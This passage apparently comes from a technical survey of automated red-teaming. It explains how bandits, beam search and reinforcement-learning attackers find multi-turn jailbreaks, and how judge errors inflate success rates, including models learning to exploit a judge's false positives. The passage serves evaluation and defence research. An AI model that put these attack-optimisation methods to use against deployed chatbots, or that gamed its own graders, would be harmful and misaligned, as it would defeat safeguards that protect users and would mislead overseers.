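A ranked beam beats both greedy selection and a random choice of survivors only if early scores predict later ones better than chance but not perfectly. Suppose exactly one of four openings leads to a severe reply. The table gives the chance that the search keeps it. The middle row assumes that this opening has the highest early score half the time and the second-highest 30% of the time.

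| Early scores predict later ones | Keep the best | Keep the best two | Keep two at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Partly | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Not at all | 25% | 50% | 50% |

If the scores predict perfectly, greedy selection keeps the right opening and the second place adds nothing. If they don't predict at all, the second place helps, but the tester could fill it at random without ranking the openings. The ranked pair beats both alternatives only in the middle row.

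Real scores can fall in either of the lower two rows, as they did on the two task sets that Novikova and colleagues used.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, argue that choosing messages turn by turn is short-sighted because the early turns of an attack may be essential yet show no harm. They trained a model to write complete plans and scored only the results. They also object to tree search because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn, while each complete plan takes only one reply per turn.

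The objection that search takes too many replies applies to searching the whole tree. With four options at each of ten turns, the whole tree contains over a million conversations, but a beam of width 2 takes only 76 replies, compared with 40 for four plans. The argument about missing early signals is stronger, because a beam can't rank conversations that all score 0. The planner succeeded on 46% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14% with GPT-5, compared with 18% and 3% for Crescendo. This gap doesn't show that planning is better than search, because Zhang and colleagues had trained the planner and Crescendo has no such training.

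The kept conversations must also differ from one another. If two conversations each have a 20% chance of leading to a severe reply, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% if their outcomes are independent, but only 20% if they are near-copies that succeed and fail together. In that case, running the second conversation adds nothing. Near-copies are a risk because language models tend to write similar attacks, as Yan and colleagues observe. Tempest shares successful approaches between branches, which may make them more alike.

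The target's randomness provides some variety, since the same approach can get different replies and lead to different conversations. *RedTWIZ* (2025) gives this as a reason to use trees. A tester can also limit how many surviving conversations come from one opening. In a beam of width 2, a limit of one would keep the question about the characters in the beam at every turn, with no extra target replies.

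## Bandits and trained attackers

A beam search usually starts each episode without using anything learned in earlier ones. If questions about the characters produced spoilers for one novel, the bookshop's tester would have to rediscover this for the next. A bandit is a learning rule that carries such lessons over by repeatedly picking among options and shifting towards those that have worked well. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler facing a row of them has to find out which pays best while paying for every pull.

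In red-teaming, each option is usually a family of messages, such as questions about characters or requests for similar novels. The bandit picks a family, and a template or a language model supplies the wording. The judge's score for the reply is the reward.

### Values and choices

The simplest bandit keeps one number per family, $Q(a)$, which estimates the reward that family $a$ tends to earn. After a reward of $r$, it updates the number:

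$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way that $Q(a)$ moves towards the latest reward. A constant $\alpha$ gives recent rewards the most weight, which helps if the target's behaviour changes during the run. However, the estimate keeps fluctuating, and with $\alpha = 0.25$ it stays about as noisy as an average of seven rewards.

A softmax rule then turns the values into probabilities, and $\varepsilon$-exploration mixes in some purely random choices. With $K$ families,

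$$p(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the bandit favours high values. A low temperature makes it favour them more.

Suppose there are seven families, with $\alpha = 0.25$, $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\tau = 1$. Every $Q$ starts at 0, so each family has a 14% chance of being picked. The bandit tries questions about characters twice and gets a reward of 1 both times. The first reward raises their value to 0.25, and the second to 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.44. Their softmax weight is now $e^{0.44} = 1.55$, against 1 for each of the other six families, so their softmax share is 20.5%. Because 15% of choices are made at random, the overall chance of picking this family again is 19.6%.

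So after two successes in two tries, the bandit still picks something else four times out of five. Even if character questions earned a reward of 1 every time, the chance of picking them would level off at 29%, because $Q$ could not rise above 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same two rewards would raise that chance to 81%. The temperature therefore has to be set to suit the size of the rewards. In a short run with mild scores, a bandit with $\tau = 1$ chooses almost at random.

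### UCB1 and Thompson sampling

The softmax rule also ignores how many tries each value is based on. A family the bandit has never tried and one that has failed all fifty tries both have a $Q$ of 0. Two other common rules take the number of tries into account.

UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound") picks the family with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}},$$

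where $\hat\mu_a$ is the family's average reward, $n_a$ is the number of times the bandit has tried it and $n$ is the total number of tries. The standard value of $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$. UCT, the rule from Monte Carlo tree search, applies this formula at every branch of a tree.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each family's success rate. With yes-or-no rewards, it usually starts from a uniform distribution, and after $s$ successes and $f$ failures it has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$. To choose a family, the bandit draws one random value from each distribution and picks the family with the highest value. If one family has succeeded in three of ten tries and another has failed both of its tries, the bandit picks the second 33% of the time. If the second family fails twice more, this falls to 18%.

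*RedTWIZ*, an attack system built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge competition, used these rules to choose among seven complete attack methods. In a test before the competition, each rule started with 200 probing conversations that cycled through the methods, followed by 200 scored ones. Round-robin kept cycling during the scored conversations. The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule picked the best method so far 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. The table gives success rates on three models from 2024.

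| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

On the Llama model, most of the methods worked at least 80% of the time, so choosing well among them gained little. On the Claude model, all three bandits at least roughly doubled the success rate with the same number of conversations. This is good evidence that a bandit helps when some methods work much better than others. The differences between the bandits are less certain, because one lucky early success can affect a whole run.

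The bandits also narrowed the search. Against the Llama model, $\varepsilon$-greedy spent 147 of its 200 conversations on one method, and Thompson sampling spent 121 on the same one. Thompson sampling never tried a different method that had succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations under round-robin. UCB used no method more than 57 times, and the team chose it for the competition partly for this reason.

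The formula explains the even spread. With $c = 2$, as in this test, ten extra tries after the probing stage lower a method's bonus by about 0.12. A method that is 12 points better than the rest therefore gets only about ten extra tries before UCB returns to the others. UCB's almost even spread was a drawback when the team used a second bandit to choose among ten categories of harm. UCB reached 85%, while $\varepsilon$-greedy reached 87.5%.

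In bandit theory, the measure of a rule's performance is its regret, the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time. If the best option has an average reward of $\mu^*$, the regret after $n$ tries is $n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward on try $t$. Under UCB1, regret grows only with the logarithm of $n$. But the total reward doesn't reflect variety, so ten near-copies of one failure count as ten successes.

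### Plain and contextual bandits

The bandits so far are plain bandits, which keep one estimate per option regardless of the situation. A contextual bandit's estimates also depend on features of the current situation. In the earlier example with follow-up questions and new subjects, a plain bandit would learn to follow up every time and succeed 17.5% of the time. A contextual bandit could learn to change the subject when the last reply gave no hint, and succeed 22.5% of the time.

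The contextual bandit, however, has to learn 63 values, one for each combination of the seven families and the nine conversation states described earlier. If a run produces 240 rewards, that averages about four rewards per value, compared with about 34 for a plain bandit, which has only seven values to learn.

Some attackers are called contextual but keep only one value per family, as in a small Stanford trial on mental-health dialogue. A bandit is plain if its choice depends only on each family's past rewards. The wording of its messages may still respond to the conversation, but the bandit hasn't learned which family suits which reply.

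### A contextual bandit over millions of instructions

Adaptive Instruction Composition, which Zymet and colleagues presented in April 2026, uses a contextual bandit to choose combinations of requests and framings, whereas WildTeaming draws them at random. Each instruction in the main experiments paired one request with one framing, which allows about 670 million combinations. The bandit could try only 10,000 per target, so it had to learn from each attempt about combinations it had never tried.

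It does this by turning texts into numbers. A language model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together converts each request and each framing into a list of 768 numbers, and a second step compresses each list to ten. Every combination therefore has 20 numbers, and similar combinations have similar numbers. Each attempt then has five steps:

1. The program draws 500 combinations at random.
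2. A small neural network with 2,201 adjustable weights predicts the reward for each one, and the program adds random noise that is larger for unfamiliar combinations.
3. The attacker model receives the combination with the highest result and writes a message from it.
4. The target replies, and a judge model labels the reply as safe or unsafe.
5. The network learns from the label. If the attack succeeded, the program bars that exact combination from further use.

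The 500 predictions need no replies from the target, so each attempt uses one target reply, as with random combination. The conversation has a single turn, and the features describe the candidate instructions instead of the target's last reply.

The noisy prediction is a form of Thompson sampling. For candidate $k$ with features $x_k$, the program draws

$$\hat r_k \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f(x_k),\, \sigma_k^2\big), \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \lambda\, g_k^\top U^{-1} g_k .$$

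Here $f(x_k)$ is the network's prediction and $g_k$ is its gradient, which shows how the prediction would change with each weight. The matrix $U$ starts as $\lambda$ times the identity matrix and grows by $g g^\top$ after each attempt, where $g$ is the gradient for the chosen combination. The variance $\sigma_k^2$ therefore shrinks for combinations similar to those already tried.

The constant $\lambda$ controls how fast this happens. In the simplest case, with a single weight and a gradient of 1, the variance starts at 1. After one attempt it falls to 0.5 if $\lambda = 1$, but to about 0.01 if $\lambda = 0.01$. A small $\lambda$ therefore makes the bandit commit quickly to what has worked.

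Zymet and colleagues compared random combination with two bandits, a "subtle" one with $\lambda = 1$ and an "aggressive" one with $\lambda = 0.1$ against Mistral 7B and $\lambda = 0.01$ against the two Llama models. The target models date from 2023 and 2024. The last column gives the average similarity between successful attacks, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

| Target | Method | Success rate | Different requests that succeeded | Similarity |
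|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Random | 0.252 | 2,408 | 0.271 |
| Mistral 7B | Subtle | 0.363 | 3,021 | 0.270 |
| Mistral 7B | Aggressive | 0.567 | 2,613 | 0.336 |
| Llama 3 70B | Random | 0.088 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtle | 0.155 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Llama 3 70B | Aggressive | 0.450 | 1,052 | 0.352 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Random | 0.183 | 1,763 | 0.266 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Subtle | 0.247 | 2,240 | 0.269 |
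| Llama 3.3 70B | Aggressive | 0.558 | 1,900 | 0.353 |

The aggressive bandit's success rate was 2.3 times that of random combination on Mistral 7B and 5.1 times on Llama 3 70B, the hardest of the three targets. All the attackers made the same number of attempts in about the same time, so extra attempts can't explain the gain.

But the aggressive bandit's attacks were more alike. On Llama 3 70B, its 4,500 successes came from 1,052 requests, or more than four per request. The subtle bandit had about a third as many successes but got them from 1,321 requests. It also succeeded with more requests than the aggressive bandit against the other two targets. A developer who wants to know how many kinds of request get through would learn more from the subtle bandit, despite its lower success rate.

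Against Mistral 7B, the aggressive bandit narrowed its search as it learned. Similarity between its attacks rose from 0.26 among its first 500 successes to 0.42 among its last. For the subtle bandit, similarity stayed between 0.26 and 0.29. Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive bandit's similarity was already 0.34 among its first 300 successes and ended about the same. It concentrated on certain subjects, especially medicine and health, but kept using a wide range of framings. Zymet and colleagues infer that the safety training of these targets covers some classes of request better than others, while no class of framing stands out in the same way.

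Using three framings in each instruction preserved more variety. On Mistral 7B, the bandit had 5,414 successes spread across 3,663 requests with three framings, compared with 5,673 across 2,613 with one. Variety was higher with three framings even though that run used a smaller $\lambda$, which should have reduced it.

The exploration rule mattered less than how the program represented texts. The success rate at the end of a run was about 0.75 with a UCB rule and 0.78 with Thompson sampling. Drawing 1,000 or 1,500 candidates per attempt instead of 500 didn't help. The bandit learned more slowly and succeeded less often when its text representations came from a model that hadn't been specially trained on similar meanings.

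Zymet and colleagues also report success on 100% of the HarmBench requests against Mistral 7B and 93% against Llama 3 70B, compared with 98% and 67% for the best earlier method. These results are weaker evidence for the bandit, because each request had up to 150 attempts, after 10,000 training attempts on other requests, and the comparison doesn't include random combination. If each random combination had a 3% chance of working on any request, 150 attempts would succeed on 99% of requests.

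### Small budgets and hard targets

Learning from similar options matters most when the attacker has few tries. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built an attacker for AI coding assistants that arranges possible requests in hierarchies, from broad classes down to specific cases. When a request gets an unsafe answer, the program raises its estimates for that case and the broader classes above it, which also makes it more likely to try related requests.

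ASTRA compared its exploration method with a bandit in a simulation with 30 types of prompt, averaged over 1,000 runs. ASTRA's method had a higher success rate with 100 to 300 conversations. With more, both methods concentrated on the most vulnerable types and reached similar rates. With 100 conversations, a plain bandit can try each type only about three times, too few to rank them, but estimates for broad classes of prompt draw on more data. With enough conversations, the bandit can rank the types without those estimates.

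The simulation may favour ASTRA because it based success rates on each prompt's attributes, and ASTRA builds its hierarchies from such attributes. The simulation also covered only the choice of prompt type for coding assistants, so the crossover could come at a different budget for a general chatbot.

Rare successes are a bigger problem for a bandit than a small budget. In Franco's tests, six fixed templates succeeded against Opus 4.8 about once in 590 attempts. If a softmax bandit were choosing among those templates, every $Q$ would stay at 0 until the first success, so it would choose uniformly at random for several hundred attempts on average.

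One way around this is to train on an easier target first. Zymet and colleagues trained the aggressive bandit on Mistral 7B, then used it against Llama 3 70B without further training. It succeeded on 25% of attempts, compared with 9% for random combination and 45% for a bandit trained on Llama 3 70B. Against Mistral 7B, the bandit trained on Llama 3 70B did almost as well as the one trained on Mistral 7B, succeeding on 55.5% of attempts compared with 56.7%.

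### A bandit over trained attackers

A bandit can only choose among the options it has, so improving those options also helps. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained ten versions of a small language model, each to write attacks in a different style, and used a plain bandit to choose among them. The training rewarded messages that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. It needed no target chatbot, so the same ten attackers could be used against any chatbot, with the bandit adapting the choice of style to each one.

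Which attacker does better depends on the number of tries. On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, an earlier trained attacker called Atoxia succeeded on 48% of requests with one try and 82% with ten. Red-Bandit with a UCB rule succeeded on 30% with one try and 93% with ten. Across six models, Atoxia did better on five with one try, but Red-Bandit did better on all six with ten. The judge was a list of refusal phrases, which is a lenient test.

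Ziakas and colleagues attribute the weak first tries to exploration, since the bandit uses some of them on styles that work badly. A further experiment on Llama 3.1 8B separated the effect of the training from that of the bandit. The table gives success rates with one try per request. The evenness of style use would be 1 if the attacker used all ten styles equally often.

| Attacker | Success rate | Evenness of style use |
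|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random style | 38.5% | 0.98 |
| Untrained, bandit | 50.9% | 0.65 |
| Trained, random style | 55.8% | 0.98 |
| Trained, bandit | 58.7% | 0.67 |

The bandit added 12 points to the untrained attacker but only three to the trained one. The test set had 104 requests, so three points is about three requests, which could easily be due to chance. Training may have made the styles more equally effective, so that choosing among them helped less.

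This experiment covered only single tries, so it doesn't show whether the good results with ten tries come from the bandit or just from having ten styles available. Choosing the best style every time is often a poor way to use ten tries. Suppose one style always works on 60% of requests and another on the remaining 40%. Repeating the better style leaves the success rate at 60%, but alternating between the two raises it to 100%. On GPT-4o, the UCB version, which spread its tries fairly evenly, beat the $\varepsilon$-greedy version by 93% to 86%.

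Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but those choices depend heavily on the rule for picking styles. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the $\varepsilon$-greedy version spent 71% of its tries on one style, while the UCB version spent 10% on it. Giving every style the same number of tries and comparing the success rates would be a better way to diagnose weaknesses.

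### Training on whole conversations

A bandit treats each choice as complete in itself: it picks an option, gets a reward and updates that option's value. In a conversation, a message may earn nothing at the time but make a later one work. Full reinforcement learning deals with this by training the attacker model on the outcome of whole conversations. A common objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

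where $\pi_\theta$ is the attacker with weights $\theta$ and $R$ is the reward for the conversation. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

Many recent attackers learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker holds a group of conversations about the same goal, and each conversation gets an advantage, which is its reward compared with the group's:

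$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}.$$

Training makes messages more likely if they come from conversations with a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. If one of four conversations succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four fail, the attacker has no difference to learn from. If each conversation has a 1% chance of success, 72% of groups of 32 independent conversations would contain no success, so the attacker learns little from a strong target at first.

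DialTree-RPO, the method in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, avoids this problem by training against a weak target, Llama 3.2 1B. The attacker starts from Llama 3.1 8B and first learns from 397 example conversations. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes four candidate messages at every point in a conversation of up to five turns, which produces a tree. The program drops malformed and off-topic branches, then keeps a random selection of the rest. Each remaining conversation earns a reward of 1 if a safety classifier finds any reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

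The branches share their early turns, so the training can compare different continuations of the same conversation. In tests on three targets, training with trees gave a success rate 9.8 points higher on average than training with separate conversations. Once trained, the attacker holds one conversation per goal, without searching.

On 200 HarmBench requests, the trained attacker succeeded 81.5% of the time on average across twelve models from 2024 and 2025, compared with 37% for the best earlier method. On Claude 4 Sonnet it succeeded on 71% of requests, while no earlier method exceeded 26%. GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, judged the replies, and only its highest harm score counted as a success. The attacker had trained against a single model with a billion parameters, so its skills evidently transferred to much larger models.

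### Which turn deserves the credit

With a single reward for the whole conversation, every message in a successful conversation gets the same credit, even those that contributed nothing. This credit assignment problem grows with the number of turns. DialTree-RPO did better as the turn limit during training rose from one to five, but slightly worse at seven. The researchers suspect that at seven turns the reward was too rare and came too late. Credit assignment may also have limited Huang and colleagues' two-message attacker.

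Wrong credit can also damage skills unrelated to persuasion. DialTree-RPO's attacker has to mark which part of its output is private reasoning and which is the message to the target. Early in training, about 60% of conversations had a negative advantage, and the updates made everything in them less likely, including the correct markers. Within 40 training steps, nearly every conversation contained a malformed output. DialTree-RPO solved this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever a conversation had a negative advantage.

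In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual turns contribute to a successful attack. They took successful conversations, removed one earlier message and its reply, and had the target answer the final message again. They classified the removed turn as redundant if the new answer was still harmful (52.9% of cases) and as critical if it was safe (47.1%). Since the target's replies are random, some turns probably count as critical only because the second answer happened to be a refusal.

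Their attacker, TRACE, uses this test during training. It multiplies the advantage of a successful conversation by a weight for each turn, which is larger if removing the turn makes the final answer less harmful. In failed conversations, it assigns more of the penalty to messages that are off topic or that are unusually blunt or mild for that stage of a conversation. A message that the target refuses gets a further penalty.

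The experiments added these parts one at a time. The table gives one-try success rates, averaged over three sets of requests and three targets from 2024 and 2025.

| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0% |
| Same credit for every turn | 72.4% |
| Turn credit in successful conversations | 77.5% |
| Turn credit in all conversations | 81.6% |
| Turn credit and refusal penalty | 85.0% |

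Ordinary reinforcement learning added 43 points, and dividing credit between turns and penalizing refusals added nearly 13 more. Part of that second gain may come from extra information, because the removal test needs one more target reply for every earlier turn in a successful conversation. The attackers in this table also trained against the models they were tested on. An attacker trained on gpt-oss-20b succeeded on only 56% of HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 80% for one trained on the Llama model itself. Better credit assignment also doesn't guarantee success on a strong target, since TRACE reached just 3.8% against GPT-6 Astra in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

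Developers can use the same credit signal for defence. He et al. trained Qwen2.5 7B to respond safely both at the final step of an attack and at the critical turns before it. TRACE's success rate against this model fell from 88% to 9%. Training on the final step alone lowered it to 10%, so most of the protection came from those examples.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, have the judge score every reply and give each message credit only for rewards that come with it or after it. If $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and $R_{t+1}$ is the sum of all later rewards, the advantage at that turn is

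$$A_t = w_1\,\frac{r_t - \text{mean}(r_t)}{\text{sd}(r_t)} + w_2\,\frac{R_{t+1} - \text{mean}(R_{t+1})}{\text{sd}(R_{t+1})},$$

where the means and standard deviations are over conversations about the same goal. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ balance immediate against future reward.

Suppose two bookshop conversations earn the rewards below. For simplicity, each conversation's credit is its total reward minus the average total for the two, without dividing by the standard deviation.

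| Conversation | Rewards by turn | Credit from the whole conversation | Credit from each turn onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| B | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |

If every message in a conversation shares the same credit or blame, training encourages A's last two messages, which got nothing, and discourages the message in B that got a hint. Scoring each message only on what happens from its turn onwards corrects both mistakes. It also gives credit to B's second message, although nobody knows whether that message helped. TRACE's removal test could help settle this.

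Across four open-weight targets and three sets of requests, this attacker succeeded on 98.3% of requests, compared with 86.6% for SEMA, which writes all its messages in advance. Each request had three attempts of up to five turns, and a harmful reply at any turn counted as a success. A second version, which weighted immediate and future rewards differently, reached 97.9%.

The comparison with SEMA is weaker evidence about credit assignment than these figures suggest. Park and colleagues reward every harmful reply, so their attacker gains by succeeding early and often, while SEMA's training rewards only the last reply. In successful attacks, their attacker got its first harmful reply at turn 1.7 on average, and SEMA at turn 3.1. When each request had one attempt and only the last reply counted, both attackers succeeded about 71% of the time on the model they had trained against. On four other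 models, Park and colleagues' attacker still led, by 57% to 44%. TRACE's experiments are better evidence for turn-level credit because they kept the same attacker and targets and changed only the training signal.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Neither form of credit assignment prevents an attacker from sending much the same message every time. The reward depends on whether an attack works and not on whether it is new, so without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is always to use the most successful message. With the penalty, the best policy for a single message is

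$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}.$$

This is the bandit's softmax rule with $\beta$ as the temperature, except that it also weights each message by its probability under the original model. Suppose two messages are equally likely at first and succeed 50% and 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained attacker uses the better one 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, it almost never uses the other, even though that message may expose a different weakness.

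Raising $\beta$ preserves variety but also keeps more messages that don't work. Ziakas and colleagues left the penalty out and relied on separate attackers for the ten styles. DialTree-RPO gets some of its variety from branching. The overlap in wording between conversations during training was 0.55 with one candidate per turn and 0.16 with four. With eight, it rose to 0.27 because the attacker began to write messages with similar meanings. The TRACE paper lists a wider range of strategies as future work.

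Barring exact repeats isn't enough to keep attacks varied either. The aggressive bandit's attacks on Mistral 7B still became increasingly similar. Any attacker that learns from a judge will also repeat messages that the judge wrongly scores as harmful.

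## How judging errors mislead the search

A judge can do two jobs in a red-teaming run. A search judge scores replies so the attacker can decide what to keep or try next, and a counting judge decides which attacks succeeded. If one judge does both jobs, the search picks the replies that judge scores highest, including its false alarms, and the judge then counts those false alarms as successes.

Suppose the bookshop's judge treats any mention of the stolen necklace as a spoiler, although the book's back cover mentions the theft. The attacker will keep conversations in which the chatbot quotes the cover. If the same judge counts the results, they will be recorded as successes. A different final judge, given the cover text, would reject them.

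*HarmBench* (2024) names PAIR and TAP as attacks that used the same judge to guide the search and to count successes, and warns that this can overfit the attack to the test measure. How much a second judge helps depends on how different it is from the first. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate dropped only modestly when a separate scoring model, rather than the judge that counted successes, chose the best of many replies. But the scoring model had the same design as the judge and similar training data, so the two probably shared many mistakes.

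### From judging errors to a wrong success rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful replies. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. With one reply per goal, the expected attack success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

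Suppose 100 of 2,000 replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of safe ones. It flags 90 harmful replies and 95 safe ones, so the measured rate is 9.25% when the true rate is 5%, and more than half of the counted successes are false alarms. With this judge, the measured rate is too high whenever the true rate is below one third, and too low when it is above that. The relative error is largest for chatbots that rarely fail.

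A judge can distort a comparison between two chatbots even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two chatbots that both give harmful replies half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each one's replies correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the first chatbot's harmful replies and flags 16% of its safe ones, the expected measured success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second chatbot, the expected rate is 60%. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

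### How search multiplies false alarms

The formula covers a single reply, but a search examines many. If a chatbot never gives a harmful reply and the judge independently flags 5% of safe ones, the chance of at least one false concern in $m$ replies is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^m.$$

If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless reply, and its errors are independent, a search that examines more replies will report more false concerns. Greedy selection with four candidates over three turns examines 12 replies and reports a false concern in 46% of episodes. A beam search of width 2 examines 20 replies and reports one in 64%. The beam search seems 18 percentage points stronger, although neither attacker found a harmful reply.

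False alarms aren't always independent. A judge that misclassifies replies on one topic may flag every reply in some episodes and none in others, which would keep the rate closer to 5%. But an attacker that learns can exploit a consistent mistake more easily.

False alarms also misdirect the search. If 1% of replies are harmful and the judge has the error rates from the example, only 15% of flagged replies are actually harmful. Greedy selection would mostly build on wrongly flagged replies. A beam search that ranks conversations by their most harmful score so far would keep favouring a wrongly flagged conversation for the rest of the episode.

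In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 replies from real attacks on four open-weight models, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper gives these counts but matches the percentages to the wrong counts.) They used a fairly broad definition of harmful, which included partial compliance and incorrect information.

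In one comparison, Best-of-N jailbreaking had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction suits a test that stops at the first flagged reply. When a test collects several flagged replies to one request, at least one is more likely to be a real success. If each had an independent 22% chance, five would include a real success about 70% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand, so wrongly flagged replies don't inflate their original results for Best-of-N jailbreaking.

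Successes that take many attempts deserve the most suspicion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains why, using the example of programs that pass their tests but contain bugs. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, and a pass on the harder tasks that remain is more likely to be false. Rao, Yu and colleagues measured this effect on mathematics problems in *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026). Human experts rejected 28% of the accepted answers to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. A language-model judge rejected only 13% of the answers in the last group, so a second automated check can miss most of the wrong answers.

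### When attackers learn the judge's mistakes

Training can make a judge's occasional errors more frequent, because the model learns to produce the answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accepted a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers planted such answers in the model's earlier training examples, then multiplied how often the model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's false positive rate alone predicted the first pattern in only six runs.

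The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, so if the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts six, each of those six has an advantage of about 0.5. A false success therefore influences training most when real successes are rare, as they are when an attacker trains against a well-defended chatbot.

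The parallel with red-teaming isn't exact, because a red-teaming judge scores the target's reply, so the attacker can exploit the judge only by getting the target to write something misleading. Also, in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, models without the planted examples showed no exploitation within 300 training steps.

The problem can appear without training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote another model's instructions so that more of that model's explanations would pass an LLM judge. The pass rate rose from 23% to 80% after the program added a stock preamble full of terms the judge tended to reward, though the preamble contributed nothing to the explanations.

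*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that its attacker did not significantly exploit the judge, and credits detailed instructions and varied scoring rules. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on familiar kinds of goals, as scored by a language-model judge like the one used in training. On unfamiliar goals, scored by different detectors, the rate rose from 21% to 29%. The second gain shows that the attacker learned more than how to exploit its judge. That gain may be smaller because the judge changed or because the goals were harder.

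### Eight judges on the same replies

Wan and colleagues compared eight judges by giving them identical replies. They also reviewed 76 papers found in a June 2025 search, most of which took their definition of harm from earlier work (23 papers) or from the judge model (18). To judge replies, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 used word lists and 13 used human labels, often in combination.

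Wan and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024) with 520 requests each. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies to the GCG attack using a written criterion. By those labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The success rates according to the judges ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts of misses and false alarms.

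| Judge | Llama 2 ASR | Llama 3 ASR | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Flagged replies that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 85% | 2.7% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 94% | 2.0% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 56% | 0.6% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 27% | 4.5% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 1.6% | 67% |
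| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 79% | 1.2% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 85% | 2.4% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 81% | 0.8% | 83% |

A judge can get the overall rate right while getting many replies wrong. GPT-4o on the 1–5 scale flagged 48 replies, as many as the human labeller, but only because the 16 harmful replies it missed were offset by 16 safe ones it flagged. These errors wouldn't cancel out in a search, because each reply is another chance for a false alarm. At the rates in the table, and if errors were independent, 20 safe replies would produce at least one false alarm 42% of the time with the word list and 15% of the time with the best GPT-4o judge.

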